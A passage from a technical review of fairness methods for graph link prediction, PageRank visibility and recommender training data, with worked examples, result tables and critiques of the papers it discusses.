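where $p_k^{\omega}$ adds up the same-group links of all members of the group and $p_k^{\chi}$ adds up their cross-group links. Take a minority of 200 people in a network of 1,000, each with eight same-group links and two cross-group links. The term is 1,600/200 − 400/800 = 7.5. It falls to zero if each member has two same-group and eight cross-group links, which is the mix we would expect if people linked at random. Group size therefore sets the target, unlike in FairDrop.

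The other term compares the links among everyone outside the group with the links into it. Both terms are zero for every group only if people mix at random and all groups have the same average number of links. So the bound reflects differences in the groups' average number of links as well as homophily.

Kose and Shen turn the first term into a penalty on the model's predicted links. They compute this penalty on small batches of nodes and add it to the training loss with weight λ. They leave out the second term because it would require the full set of pairs. The first term alone is enough to equalise the average number of predicted links per person only when there are two groups.

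This penalty is very close to the measure that later judges it. Dividing both parts of the term by the size of the group gives the average predicted probability for pairs inside the group and for pairs that join it to everyone else. Training thus reduces a version of the parity gap directly, one group at a time. The results, averaged over five splits, are strong. (In the table, the gaps and AUC are in points.)

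| Network | Method | AUC | Demographic parity gap | Equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | GNN | 94.43 | 27.01 | 9.11 |
| | FairAdj | 82.01 | 14.76 | 7.35 |
| | FairWire penalty | 92.18 | 4.76 | 2.05 |
| Citeseer | GNN | 96.16 | 27.40 | 7.37 |
| | FairAdj | 84.76 | 16.00 | 5.91 |
| | FairWire penalty | 96.00 | 8.62 | 1.29 |
| Amazon Computer | GNN | 96.13 | 23.70 | 5.51 |
| | FairWire penalty, λ = 0.5 | 93.86 | 15.36 | 0.17 |

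FairAdj ran out of memory on the Amazon network, whose edges join products that customers often buy together. The sensitive attribute in this network is the product category, so it is unclear whether the gap is unfair to anyone. The same is true when the attribute is a paper's topic.

### FairEGM: imitating new nodes and edges

Current, He and colleagues (2022), in *FairEGM*, go beyond existing edges. Their three variants change a GNN's calculations as if someone had edited the graph, without storing a larger graph. Each trains on two losses. The first, $L_R$, measures how badly the model reconstructs the graph's edges. The second, which they call link divergence, is

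$$L_D = \sum_{v} D_{KL}\big(P_S \,\|\, f(v)\big)$$

where $P_S$ contains each group's share of the population and *f*(*v*) contains each group's share of the total score that the model gives to *v*'s possible partners. $D_{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. In a half-female network, a person who gives 80% of their total score to women and 20% to men contributes 0.22. Because the loss treats every person separately, one person's preference for women can't cancel another's preference for men, as it can in the average over pairs that FairAdj uses.

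Instead of adding the two losses together, FairEGM keeps two sets of parameters. $L_R$ changes only the ordinary GNN weights, and $L_D$ changes only the parameters that imitate the edit, with a multiplier λ that sets the strength of the fairness updates (1 in the experiments). The variants differ in those parameters:

- Global fairness optimisation (GFO) gives every node an artificial partner with features of its own. In practice, it adds a freely chosen list of numbers to each node during the first round of averaging. On Cora, this means about 3.9 million extra parameters.
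- Constrained fairness optimisation (CFO) adds a few artificial nodes that connect to everyone, and learns their features and edge weights. With ten such nodes, Cora needs about 41,000 extra parameters.
- Fair edge weighting (FEW) multiplies the weight of each existing edge by a learned number. The number can be negative, and the two directions of an edge can have different weights.

FEW resembles FairAdj without the rule that weights add up to 1. GFO and CFO leave the edges between real people as they are.

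Current and colleagues compared the methods by measuring how far the mix of groups among each node's 10, 20 or 40 nearest nodes by embedding diverged from the mix in the whole network. The next table gives the average divergence over 20 runs for the 10 and 40 nearest nodes. The sensitive attribute is gender in the Facebook dataset and topic in the other datasets.

| Method | Citeseer, 10 | Citeseer, 40 | Cora, 10 | Cora, 40 | Facebook, 10 | Facebook, 40 | PubMed, 10 | PubMed, 40 |
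|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected GNN | 4.88 | 1.85 | 3.79 | 0.91 | 0.136 | 0.023 | 2.43 | 0.19 |
| GFO | 2.30 | 0.17 | 3.47 | 0.13 | 0.066 | 0.008 | 1.52 | 0.20 |
| CFO, 10 nodes | 1.94 | 0.23 | 3.38 | 0.24 | 0.170 | 0.007 | 2.61 | 0.20 |
| CFO, 100 nodes | 2.34 | 0.27 | 3.32 | 0.15 | 0.101 | 0.008 | 2.06 | 0.17 |
| FEW | 4.17 | 1.17 | 3.81 | 0.72 | 0.217 | 0.017 | 2.31 | 0.20 |
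| FairAdj | 6.54 | 2.16 | 7.09 | 2.51 | 0.411 | 0.033 | 5.72 | 3.30 |

GFO and CFO made long lists much more representative on Citeseer and Cora, and AUC never fell more than 3.5 points below the uncorrected model's. The short lists that users look at improved less. On Cora, the change from 3.79 to 3.47 for lists of ten is about the size of its standard error. FEW was the weakest variant, which fits the theory that reweighting existing edges has a limited effect.

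On Facebook there was little to correct. The uncorrected model's divergence was 0.023, and random lists of 40 would average about 0.013 with two groups. In networks with many topics, a short list can miss a topic entirely, which makes the divergence infinite. A topic with 7% of the papers would be missing from about half of all random lists of ten, so the finite values in the table must depend on how the program replaces zeros. The lists can also include nodes that are already linked, so they partly measure existing friendships.

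The GNNs in this experiment seem to have learned little about the graphs. By the paper's formula, a model that scored every pair 0.5 would have a reconstruction loss of about 1.39. The uncorrected models had losses between 1.25 and 1.31, and an AUC of only 73 on Cora. It is unclear whether FairEGM would still reduce accuracy only slightly with a better-trained model.

In an appendix, Current and colleagues test a simpler alternative that adds λ times the link divergence to the ordinary loss and trains all the GNN's weights on the result. With λ at 10,000 or more, it did about as well as FairEGM overall and better on Cora for lists of 10 and 20. The improvement therefore doesn't require imitating graph edits. They see interpretability as FairEGM's advantage, since one can inspect what the artificial nodes have learned, but they admit that those nodes may have features no real node could have.

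### Moving two groups' connection patterns together

The repair method that Laclau and colleagues tested against Fairwalk changes the graph before any model trains on it. It describes each person by their row in the adjacency matrix, which lists their links, and makes the rows of one group resemble those of the other. To match people between the groups, it uses optimal transport, a mathematical theory of moving goods from one set of places to another at the lowest total cost. The squared distance between two people's rows takes the place of the cost of moving goods.

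An invented network has two women, Ann and Beth, and two men, Carl and Dan. Ann is friends with Beth, Beth with Carl, and Carl with Dan. If Ann is matched with Carl and Beth with Dan, the adjacency-matrix rows in each pair differ in one entry, for a total of 2. The other possible matching gives a total of 6, so optimal transport chooses the first. Because the groups are equal in size, the repair replaces both rows in each pair with their average.

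| Person | Links before (Ann, Beth, Carl, Dan) | Links after (Ann, Beth, Carl, Dan) |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0, ½ |
| Beth | 1, 0, 1, 0 | ½, 0, 1, 0 |
| Carl | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, ½ |
| Dan | 0, 0, 1, 0 | ½, 0, 1, 0 |

Ann and Dan, who had no link before, now have one with half weight. The cross-group share of the total weight has risen from a third to a half, and each woman has the same connections as the man matched with her, so nobody could tell a person's gender from their row. Unlike FairAdj, this method can create the cross-group edges that a segregated network lacks.

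If the groups differ in size, the repair weights the two patterns by population share. In a network with a 20% minority, minority members keep 20% of their own pattern and take 80% from their matches in the majority, while majority members keep 80% of theirs. This is an odd result for a fairness method, because the minority has to change far more than the majority.

Laclau and colleagues support their approach with a theorem about disparate impact, a ratio of link rates that equals 1 at parity. If the groups are the same size and predictions are homophilous, the ratio of cross-group to same-group link rates is no closer to 1 than the ratio between the two groups' own link rates. Equal link rates for the groups are therefore necessary but not sufficient for parity between pairs. For example, two completely separate groups with equally many links have a group ratio of 1 and a pair ratio of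 0. The repair helps because it aligns whole connection patterns, a much stronger condition than equal link rates.

### Group fairness against individual fairness

Individual fairness requires that similar people receive similar treatment. A repair that only aligns two groups can break this rule by matching two similar women with very different men. Laclau and colleagues therefore add a penalty, with weight λ, for separating people in the same group who originally had similar connections. In their nine-person example, the repair with λ = 0 blurs the structure within and between groups, while a positive λ leaves the structure within each group almost intact.

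The following results use node2vec on the repaired graphs. Assortativity measures homophily in the graph, where 0 means random mixing and 1 means complete separation. Consistency measures individual fairness, and higher is better.

| Network and attribute | Repair | Assortativity | AUC | Disparate impact | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political blogs, leaning | none | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.75 |
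| | λ = 0 | 0.14 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.77 |
| | λ = 1 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.25 | 0.91 |
| Facebook, gender | none | 0.09 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| | λ = 0 | 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| | λ = 1 | 0.05 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Co-authors, continent | none | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.14 | 0.91 |
| | λ = 0 | 0.00 | 0.78 | 1.26 | 0.93 |
| | λ = 1 | 0.04 | 0.81 | 1.02 | 0.95 |

On the political blogs data, raising λ from 0 to 1 improved consistency from 0.77 to 0.91 but erased more than half of the gain in disparate impact. The parameter is also hard to set, because a value of just 0.005 raised assortativity from 0.14 to 0.59.

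On the co-author network, where Fairwalk had no effect, the repair reached parity but lowered AUC by 17 points or more. With λ = 0 it overshot, and the model predicted links between continents 26% more often than links within them. With λ = 1 it came closer to parity and also had better AUC and consistency, so a stronger individual-fairness penalty doesn't always reduce group fairness.

Adding random cross-group edges to the political blogs graph gave a disparate impact of 0.43 and an AUC of 0.53, barely better than guessing, so the choice of edges matters. The embedding method matters too. With conditional network embedding instead of node2vec, the repair with λ = 0 raised disparate impact on the blogs from 0.03 to 0.83 and lowered AUC from 0.93 to 0.86, which is still well above node2vec's AUC without any repair.

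*Obtaining Dyadic Fairness by Optimal Transport* (2022) argues that this repair ignores node attributes, which also affect predictions and their fairness. The repair is also hard to apply to large networks because it can put fractional weights on a large share of all pairs, and a network of a million people has about half a trillion pairs.

### Extending the bound to predicted probabilities

The bounds for FairAdj and FairWire apply to raw inner products, but a link predictor usually converts these to probabilities with a sigmoid function. This can create a gap between same-group and cross-group pairs even when their average inner products are equal. Suppose all cross-group pairs have an inner product of 2, while half of the same-group pairs have 6 and half have −2. Both averages are 2, but the average probability is 0.88 for cross-group pairs and 0.56 for same-group pairs.

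Kariotakis and Konar (2026), in *FairProp*, prove a bound that takes this into account and holds for any number of groups:

$$\Delta_{DP} \le L\,Q\,\|\Sigma\|_2\left(2\delta + \sum_{k}(2\alpha_k + w_k)\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(C_k)}\right)$$

$L$ is 1/4 for the sigmoid, and $\delta$ now limits the distance between any two groups' averages. $C_k$ is the covariance of the embeddings within group $k$, so the square root measures how widely the group spreads around its average. The factors $\alpha_k$ and $w_k$ depend only on group sizes. Equal averages are no longer enough to guarantee parity, because the spread within groups also matters.

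The bound can be very loose. For two equal groups whose embeddings have a length of at most 1, a spread of 0.5 and identical averages, it allows a gap of 0.50. But probabilities computed from such embeddings always lie between 0.27 and 0.73, so the gap cannot exceed 0.46.

The ICLR Blog Track commentary suggested correcting the embeddings instead of the edges, by forcing the group averages close together. FairProp does this without changing the edge weights. After each round of averaging, it shifts the embeddings of all members of a group by the same amount so that the group averages coincide. Kariotakis and Konar compared it with its uncorrected base model, APPNP, and with other methods over 20 runs. The values are in percentage points.

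| Method | Cora AUC | Cora gap | Citeseer AUC | Citeseer gap | PubMed AUC | PubMed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APPNP | 90.8 | 3.1 | 88.5 | 1.4 | 95.7 | 8.1 |
| FairProp | 89.7 | 0.3 | 87.5 | 0.2 | 94.2 | 0.3 |
| FairAdj | 91.5 | 1.9 | 88.8 | 1.3 | 96.9 | 5.0 |
| FairWire penalty | 81.1 | 0.0 | 81.7 | 0.0 | 91.7 | 0.1 |

FairProp almost eliminated the gap and lowered AUC by at most 1.5 points. However, the uncorrected gap on Cora was only 3.1 points here, compared with 27.0 in Kose and Shen's experiment and 53.5 in the original FairDrop paper, although all three models had an AUC of about 90. This is likely because the gap depends on how widely the scores are spread, while AUC depends only on their order. For example, if same-group pairs have an inner product of 2 and cross-group pairs have an inner product of 1, the gap in probability is 15 points. Shrinking every embedding to a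 tenth of its length reduces the gap to 0.25 points without changing the ranking, so every user would see the same suggestions. Gaps near zero in this table may therefore mean very little for users. Comparing the top-ranked pairs before and after correction would show whether the suggestions changed.

FairAdj's results vary just as much between papers. Its AUC on Cora is 57 in Current and colleagues' experiment, about 80 in the FairDrop and FairWire papers, and 91.5 here. Differences in models, data splits and tuning evidently affect the results as much as the correction does.

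### Less weight for cross-group edges

FnRGNN, a method by Park and Lim (2025), moves the weights in the opposite direction. It predicts a number for each person, such as a basketball player's minutes per game, and aims for similar predictions across groups. It sets the weight of an edge between *i* and *j* to

$$\alpha_{ij} = \mathrm{sim}(x_i, x_j)\cdot e^{-\gamma\,\mathbb{1}[s_i \ne s_j]}$$

where the first factor measures how similar their features are and the second reduces the weight if they belong to different groups. With γ = 1, a cross-group edge counts for 37% of an equally similar same-group edge. Park and Lim's aim is to stop the GNN from spreading bias between neighbours.

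In link prediction, lowering cross-group weights would tend to lower the scores of cross-group pairs and widen the parity gap. Predicting a number for each person doesn't require scoring pairs, so whether to raise or lower the weights can depend on the task. But the averaging argument of Li and colleagues is a reason for caution even here, because in a homophilous network, less cross-group weight keeps the groups' average embeddings further apart. Kariotakis and Konar show that with a linear output layer, the gap in average predictions depends on that distance.

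FnRGNN can still succeed because it also has one part that aligns the groups' embeddings and another that aligns their predictions. On a Pokec network with region as the attribute, its gap in average predictions was 0.017, with a mean squared error of 0.062. A GNN that only matched the groups' average predictions had a smaller gap (0.008) but seven times the error. Since this comparison tests all three parts together, it doesn't show whether the lower cross-group weights helped or the other two parts made up for them.

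## Adding and rewiring edges to make a minority more visible

Reweighting and deleting edges do little for people who already have too few links, and few of the corrections so far create new ones. The methods in this section add or move edges so that other people come across a group's members more often. They try to improve the group's position in the whole network rather than equalize link rates across types of pairs.

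Many recommenders favour people who already have many links, and every accepted suggestion adds to that advantage. A minority with few well-connected members could therefore fall further behind even if nobody's preferences change.

### What ordinary recommenders do to a minority's visibility

Ferrara's thesis *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) includes simulations of this feedback that first appeared in *Link recommendations* by Ferrara, Karimi and colleagues (2022). Each simulated network has 1,000 people, 30% of them in the minority, who follow about 30 others on average. People with more followers are more likely to gain new ones. Each group has a homophily setting between 0 and 1. Above 0.5, its members prefer to follow their own group, and below 0.5 they prefer the other group (heterophily). The researchers tried every combination of 11 settings per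 group.

They tested five recommenders, none of which uses group membership:

- Personalised PageRank suggests the people whom a random walk starting from the user visits most.
- Who-to-follow, from Twitter, suggests people followed by the user's "circle of trust", which it also finds with a random walk.
- Two-hops suggests the people followed by the most people whom the user follows.
- Common-followed suggests people who follow the same accounts as the user.
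- Node2vec suggests the person with the most similar embedding.

In every round, each user follows the top suggestion and drops a random existing link. After the simulation's 30 rounds, someone who follows 30 people has about 37% of their original links left. Visibility is the minority's share of the top 10% of people by PageRank, so a proportional result would be 30 people out of 100.

| Recommender | Effect on the minority's visibility |
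|---|---|
| Personalised PageRank, who-to-follow, two-hops | Little change in most networks. It falls when both groups are heterophilic and when both have a homophily of 0.8. It can rise when the minority is the more homophilic group (0.9 against 0.7). |
| Common-followed | The largest changes, in both directions. It falls sharply when the minority is homophilic and the majority heterophilic, and rises for larger minorities when both groups are homophilic. |
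| Node2vec | Smaller and more balanced changes. It falls when both groups are heterophilic and rises for larger minorities when both are homophilic. |

Ferrara and colleagues conclude that four of the five recommenders reduce the minority's visibility more often than the majority's. But this reduction doesn't always make representation less proportional. If both groups have a homophily of 0.2, the model's linking formula implies that the minority eventually receives five-sixths of all links, because the large majority prefers to follow it. A recommender that reduces the minority's visibility from that level may bring it closer to the proportional 30%. If both groups have a homophily of 0.8, the formula gives the minority only a sixth of the links, so reducing its visibility probably hurts a group that was already under-represented.

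In heterophilic networks, the first three recommenders raised the share of the minority's links that stayed inside the group, but the minority's visibility fell. All the recommenders except node2vec also made follower counts more unequal.

In *Exposure Inequality in People Recommender Systems*, Fabbri, Croci and colleagues (2021) ran similar simulations on data from Tuenti, a Spanish social network, and let users reject suggestions. They split a sample of 500,000 users by age and made four altered versions with different group sizes and homophily. In each of 20 rounds, a fifth of the users received three suggestions each, drawn from their friends' friends. A sufficiently homophilic minority gained a disproportionate share of exposure from every recommender, while a heterophilic one was underexposed. How users decided which suggestions to accept mattered less than the network and the recommender.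 With some recommenders, most new links in both groups went to a few "super-star" users, so a gain for the minority as a whole may not reach most of its members.

The two studies define homophily differently, so this result does not necessarily conflict with the losses at 0.8 in the other study. In the Tuenti version where both groups are homophilic, 90% of each group's links stay inside the group. In the model of Ferrara and colleagues, a homophily of 0.8 keeps 95% of the majority's links inside the group in the long run, but only 44% of the minority's, because popular majority members attract the rest.

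### PageRank and who-to-follow suggestions

PageRank measures how often a random walk visits each person in the long run. At each step, the walk follows a random outgoing link with probability 1 − α, or restarts from someone chosen at random with probability α, usually 0.15. If *P* contains the step probabilities and *v* the restart probabilities, the scores π satisfy

$$\pi^{\top} = (1-\alpha)\,\pi^{\top}P + \alpha\,v^{\top}$$

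A person scores highly if many people follow them, especially people who score highly themselves and follow few others.

Personalised PageRank always restarts its random walk from the same user, so its scores measure how easily each person can be reached from that user. A service can suggest the highest-scoring people whom the user doesn't yet follow. Ordinary PageRank is the average of these personalised scores over all users. If a 30% minority has 20% of the PageRank, then on average 20% of the visits in a user's walk go to its members. The minority is then likely to receive less than 30% of the suggestions, though this is only a rough guide because many of those visits go to people the user already follows.

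### Moving edges to raise a group's PageRank

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Edge Rewiring Strategies for Enhancing PageRank Fairness*, call a network unfair to a group if the group's share of PageRank is below its share of the population. Their method rewires a fixed number of edges to raise the group's PageRank as much as possible. Each time, person *i* stops following *j* and follows *k* instead.

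Rewiring keeps the number of edges the same, whereas adding edges makes a network denser and deleting them makes it sparser. Rewiring also tends to change the network's connectivity less. If person *i*'s link to *j* is redirected to someone else, *i* follows as many people as before, but *j* loses a follower. Rewiring suits a list of suggestions with a fixed number of slots better than it suits friendships, because a service can replace a suggestion but can't easily make someone drop a friend.

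If *i* follows several people equally, the gain in the group's PageRank is approximately

$$\Delta \approx \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\cdot\frac{1}{d_i}\cdot\sigma_i\,(\eta_k - \eta_j)$$

where $d_i$ is the number of people *i* follows and $\sigma_i$ is *i*'s PageRank. $\eta_k$ is the share of visits that a personalised walk from *k* makes to the disadvantaged group. (The exact formula also corrects for walks that return to *i*.) Suppose *i* has 0.5% of all PageRank and follows ten people. Replacing someone with η = 0.1 by someone with η = 0.4 raises the group's share by about 0.085 percentage points.

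The best rewirings thus move a prominent person's link from someone far from the group to someone whose own links lead mostly into it. The objective depends only on the group's total, so raising many members a little can score the same as raising one member a lot.

The exact version of the algorithm calculates the gain from redirecting each existing edge to each possible new target, makes the best change and repeats. On a network of 1,222 political blogs with 16,717 edges, that means about 20 million combinations per round. A faster version estimates σ and η by random sampling. Each sample divides the network into trees and assigns everyone a root, which has the same probability distribution as the last person a personalised walk visits before restarting. The share of samples in which *k*'s root belongs to the disadvantaged group therefore estimates η for *k*. The faster version also considers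 only the targets with the highest η, keeping just enough that every person has at least one they don't yet follow.

Liu and colleagues made 50 rewirings in each of six tests.

| Network | Disadvantaged group | Share of members | Share of PageRank before rewiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political books | lesser-known books | 53.3% | 52.6% |
| Political blogs | less visible blogs | 48.5% | 33.2% |
| DBLP co-authors | first published in 2016 or later | 8.0% | 6.1% |
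| DBLP co-authors | under-represented gender | 25.7% | 24.9% |
| DBLP co-authors, larger network | fewer collaborators | 18.5% | 17.5% |
| LinkedIn | fewer connections | 62.6% | 62.5% |

According to the paper's plots, their algorithms raised the group's PageRank more than random rewiring or two adapted link-adding methods did on all six. In a small illustrative network, a single rewiring raised the share from 13% to 17%. On the gender data, the fast version took 23 seconds and the exact version almost 19 hours, and their final shares were within 1% of each other. The fast version processed LinkedIn's 3.2 million profiles in under five minutes.

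However, only one of these groups is demographic, and its PageRank was just 0.8 percentage points below its share of authors. The large shortfall on the blogs network may also depend on how researchers build the network or define the groups. *Fairness-aware PageRank via Edge Reweighting* (Wang, Zhou and Gionis, 2025) reports an almost even split of 48% and 52% on a nearly identical set of blogs.

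### Reweighting instead of rewiring

Wang and colleagues object that adding or deleting edges relies on link recommendations, which users may not accept. They keep every edge and change only the probability that a random walk follows it. A social network could do this by showing more posts from some contacts and fewer from others.

Their algorithm, FairGD, repeatedly adjusts these probabilities to reduce the squared difference between each group's PageRank and a chosen target. An optional limit keeps each probability close to its original value. The target isn't always reachable. With a restart probability of 0.15 and uniform restarts, a 30% minority must have between 4.5% and 89.5% of the PageRank, and missing links can narrow that range further.

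FairGD was compared with versions of Fairwalk and CrossWalk changed to choose groups in proportion to the target instead of equally. Fairwalk's inventors had suggested this kind of tuning but didn't test it. All three methods came close to the target on a network called MIND, but FairGD changed the step probabilities less. When the target was half the PageRank for each group, the rankings within groups correlated with the original rankings at 0.97 under FairGD, 0.82 under Fairwalk and 0.81 under CrossWalk. On the blogs and Twitter networks, FairGD generally came closer to the target than the other two methods.

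FairGD requires the right mix of links across the network as a whole, not for each person. This is why its changes are smaller, but some users' suggestions may remain as one-sided as before.

### Adding edges to make people easier to reach

PageRank measures how often a random walk arrives at someone. *Promoting Fairness in Information Access within Social Networks* (Liu, Zehmakan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by three of the rewiring researchers, measures how hard it is for information to travel between people. It treats every edge as a one-ohm resistor. The effective resistance between two people is the voltage needed to drive one unit of current from one to the other. It is 1 if their only connection is a single edge and 2 if their only route has two edges. With two separate two-edge routes it is 1, because current flows through both, whereas a shortest-path measure would ignore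 the second route. Effective resistance is also proportional to the average time a random walk takes to go from one person to the other and back.

For each person, Liu and colleagues add up the resistances to everyone else. A group's score *I* is the average of its members' totals, and a lower score means better access. Unfairness is the disadvantaged group's score minus the advantaged group's.

Suppose four people form a line, with a woman at each end and two men in the middle. Each woman's total distance to the others is 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 and each man's is 1 + 1 + 2 = 4, so the unfairness is 2. Linking the two women turns the line into a ring, where everyone's total is 4 and the unfairness is zero. Linking one woman to the man two steps away would only halve the unfairness. The same-group edge is therefore the better correction, although a method that aims for parity between pair types might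 favour the cross-group edge.

The algorithm adds edges one at a time, each time choosing the edge that most reduces

$$F = (1-\lambda)\,R + \lambda\,(I_S^2 + I_T^2)$$

The graph resistance *R* is half the average total over everyone in the network, so it measures efficiency. $I_S$ and $I_T$ are the scores of the advantaged and disadvantaged groups. Only efficiency counts when λ = 0, and only the fairness term counts when λ = 1. Every added edge lowers *F*, because an extra route can't make it harder for current to flow.

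| Network | Unfairness before | After 50 added edges, λ = 0 | After 50 added edges, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political blogs | 56 | 24 | 4 |
| Facebook | 67 | 45 | 20 |

The fairness term reduced efficiency only slightly. On Facebook, the final graph resistance was 451 with the term and 447 without it, a difference of less than 1%. On the blogs network, unfairness fell by 52 points with the term and by 32 without it (λ = 0), so much of the improvement came from adding edges chosen for efficiency alone. Simple rules, such as linking the best-connected members of the two groups, helped little and widened the gap on some networks.

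The fairness term measures the gap only indirectly. With a graph resistance near 450, each group's score on Facebook is around 900, and the squares sum to about 1.6 million. A gap of 67 contributes only about 2,200 of that. Efficiency, at around 450, would also have almost no influence even at λ = 0.2, unless the program rescales the two terms. The fairness term may work partly because it counts both groups equally, however small the disadvantaged one is, whereas *R* counts every person equally. That can't be the main reason on the blogs network, where the groups are almost the same size. Squaring also gives extra weight to the worse-off group, which may matter more there.

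A faster version represents people as points and, in each round, links two that are as far apart as possible. At its loosest accuracy setting, it took 34 seconds on the Facebook data, compared with almost nine hours for the exact calculation. The two ended with nearly the same unfairness.

The most useful edges can be hard to create in practice because they tend to join people in remote parts of the network, who may have no friends in common. A recommender that suggests friends of friends would never propose such pairs, and users may have little reason to accept such suggestions. Liu and colleagues count every chosen edge as added. For future work, they suggest recommending more edges than needed so that about the right number form. If one suggestion in ten succeeded, 50 new edges would take about 500 suggestions, and the edges that formed might not be the ones that help the disadvantaged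 group most.

### Evidence from real users

The simulations and edge-changing experiments measure people's positions in a network, not whether minority members receive more messages, job offers or useful contacts. Ferrara and colleagues assume that all five recommenders make equally relevant suggestions, and neither edge-changing method was evaluated by running link prediction on the altered network. Any loss in AUC or precision is therefore unknown.

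There seems to be no published test in which a service added or rewired edges for real users to make a demographic minority more visible. LinkedIn has run large experiments on its "People You May Know" suggestions. Popular Science's *LinkedIn's recent social research reveals what helps get people jobs* describes one that varied the algorithm between 2015 and 2019, but it studied job mobility.

The closest test of fairness involved members who rarely use LinkedIn. According to VentureBeat's *LinkedIn says it reduced bias in its connection suggestion algorithm*, the company re-ranked its suggestions to give qualified infrequent and frequent members equal representation. Invitations to infrequent members rose by 5.44% and connections with them by 4.8%, without a major effect on frequent members. If both figures use the same baseline, the extra invitations led to connections about 88% as often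 as the usual ones did. But LinkedIn chose among people its model had already scored as suitable, and they are probably much easier to connect than strangers in distant parts of a network.

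## Resampling and reweighting users in recommender training data

For film and music services, the usual concern is consumer fairness. If a group gets worse recommendations because it is small and contributes little to the average error, the simplest correction is to make it count more in training. This needs no new model and uses only what people watched or played, unlike methods that add interactions chosen by a model.

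### Equal weight for unequal groups

Take a service with 750 men and 250 women. Undersampling keeps all the women and 250 randomly chosen men, so it discards half of the users. Oversampling keeps everyone and includes each woman's history three times. Reweighting includes everyone once and multiplies each user's part of the training loss by

$$w_g = \frac{N}{G\,n_g}$$

where *N* is the number of users, *G* the number of groups and $n_g$ the size of the user's group. Each man gets a weight of 1,000/(2 × 750) = 0.67 and each woman 1,000/(2 × 250) = 2, so both groups have a total weight of 500.

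For a fixed model, undersampling and reweighting give the same expected average loss, which is halfway between the men's average loss and the women's. In undersampling, each man has a one-in-three chance of being kept and every woman is kept, which is the same ratio as the weights of 0.67 for men and 2 for women.

This equivalence requires a training loss that is a sum over users, and some recommenders have no such loss. A user-based nearest-neighbour method, for example, looks for the people most similar to a given user, so if every woman appears three times, a user's three nearest neighbours may all be copies of the same woman.

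Weighting also keeps more of the data than undersampling. If individual losses have the same variance σ² in both groups, the balanced average has a variance of σ²/750 with weighting and σ²/500 with undersampling, so the weighted data are about as informative as 750 equally weighted users and the undersampled data as 500. With undersampling, the result also depends on which men end up in the sample, although a program could draw new men in every round of training, much as FairDrop draws new edges.

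Neither method adds information about women, since the model still has the same 250 histories. But balancing can change how the model trades off errors for men against errors for women. Suppose a model must give everyone the same score for a film that 60% of men and 20% of women like. Trained on all users, it gives a score of 50%, which is 10 points too low for men and 30 points too high for women. Balanced training moves the score to 40%, which is 20 points off for both. If the model can already predict from people's histories who will like the film, it doesn't have to make this trade-off, and balancing should change little.

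### Repeating women's listening histories

Small groups don't always get worse recommendations. Ekstrand, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *All The Cool Kids, How Do They Fit In?*, compared recommendation quality by age and gender on two datasets and also resampled users by gender. The differences they found only sometimes corresponded to group size.

Melchiorre, Rekabsaz and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating gender fairness of recommendation algorithms in the music domain*, tested oversampling on six algorithms. Their data from the music site Last.fm covered 15,557 men, 4,415 women and about 100,000 tracks. In each of five runs, they trained on 60% of the users and repeated women's full histories until both genders appeared equally often. They then tested each model on users outside the training set, using 80% of each user's tracks as input to predict the rest. The table gives the NDCG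 of the top ten tracks before and after oversampling.

| Algorithm | Men, before | Men, after | Women, before | Women, after | Gap, before | Gap, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most popular tracks, same list for everyone | 0.045 | 0.044 | 0.049 | 0.051 | 0.004 | 0.007 |
| ItemKNN, tracks with similar listeners | 0.313 | 0.304 | 0.259 | 0.250 | 0.054 | 0.054 |
| SLIM, learned similarities between tracks | 0.378 | 0.372 | 0.315 | 0.312 | 0.063 | 0.060 |
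| ALS, embeddings | 0.251 | 0.248 | 0.205 | 0.204 | 0.046 | 0.044 |
| BPR, embeddings trained for ranking | 0.129 | 0.124 | 0.117 | 0.116 | 0.012 | 0.008 |
| MultiVAE, a neural network | 0.197 | 0.188 | 0.173 | 0.166 | 0.024 | 0.023 |

Among the five personalised algorithms, the NDCG gap between men and women narrowed by at most 0.004. Women's NDCG fell with all five, so the gap narrowed only where men lost more than women. The recall results look slightly better for women, who gained 0.001 with BPR, stayed level with ALS and lost with the other three.

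Melchiorre and colleagues call the improvement marginal but still valuable, because most algorithms, except ItemKNN and MultiVAE, showed no significant loss of accuracy. That argument is weak, because the correction left the women themselves with slightly worse recommendation lists.

The results fit the idea of a compromise. The most-popular list, which is the same for everyone, was the only recommender for which oversampling improved NDCG for women. Women already had the higher NDCG on that list, so the gender gap widened. The personalised algorithms can respond to each listener's history, so they had less of a compromise for oversampling to shift.

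Some of women's losses may come from the extra noise that large weights create. By the variance calculation above, the roughly 12,000 training users had an effective sample size of only about 8,300 equally weighted users after oversampling.

Balancing the number of users also leaves the amount of data unequal. On average, men in this dataset had listened to 153 of the tracks and women to 101. Before oversampling, women were 22% of the users and had about 16% of the user–track edges. Afterwards, they were half of the training users but still had about 40% of the edges. Balancing edges instead would require repeating each woman's history even more often.

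SLIM, the most accurate algorithm, had the largest gap between men and women. But women's NDCG was much higher with SLIM (0.315) than with BPR (0.117), so switching to BPR for its small gap would reduce their NDCG by almost two-thirds.

### Matching 278 women with 278 men

Undersampling had a somewhat larger effect in an older experiment, which measured the mix of recommended films rather than their quality. *Bias Disparity in Recommendation Systems* (Tsintzou, Pitoura and Tsaparas, 2018) used data from MovieLens 1M, a public set of a million film ratings, on 981 men and 278 women who had each rated at least 90 action or romance films. A user-based nearest-neighbour method recommended films that similar people had rated.

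The researchers measured a group's bias towards a genre by dividing the genre's share of the group's selections by the genre's share of the films. A value of 1 means the group chose the genre in proportion to its share of the films. They then repeated the experiment with a random sample of 278 men.

| Women's bias towards | In their own selections | In recommendations, 981 men | In recommendations, 278 men |
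|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 0.97 | 1.14 | 1.08 |
| Romance | 1.03 | 0.85 | 0.92 |

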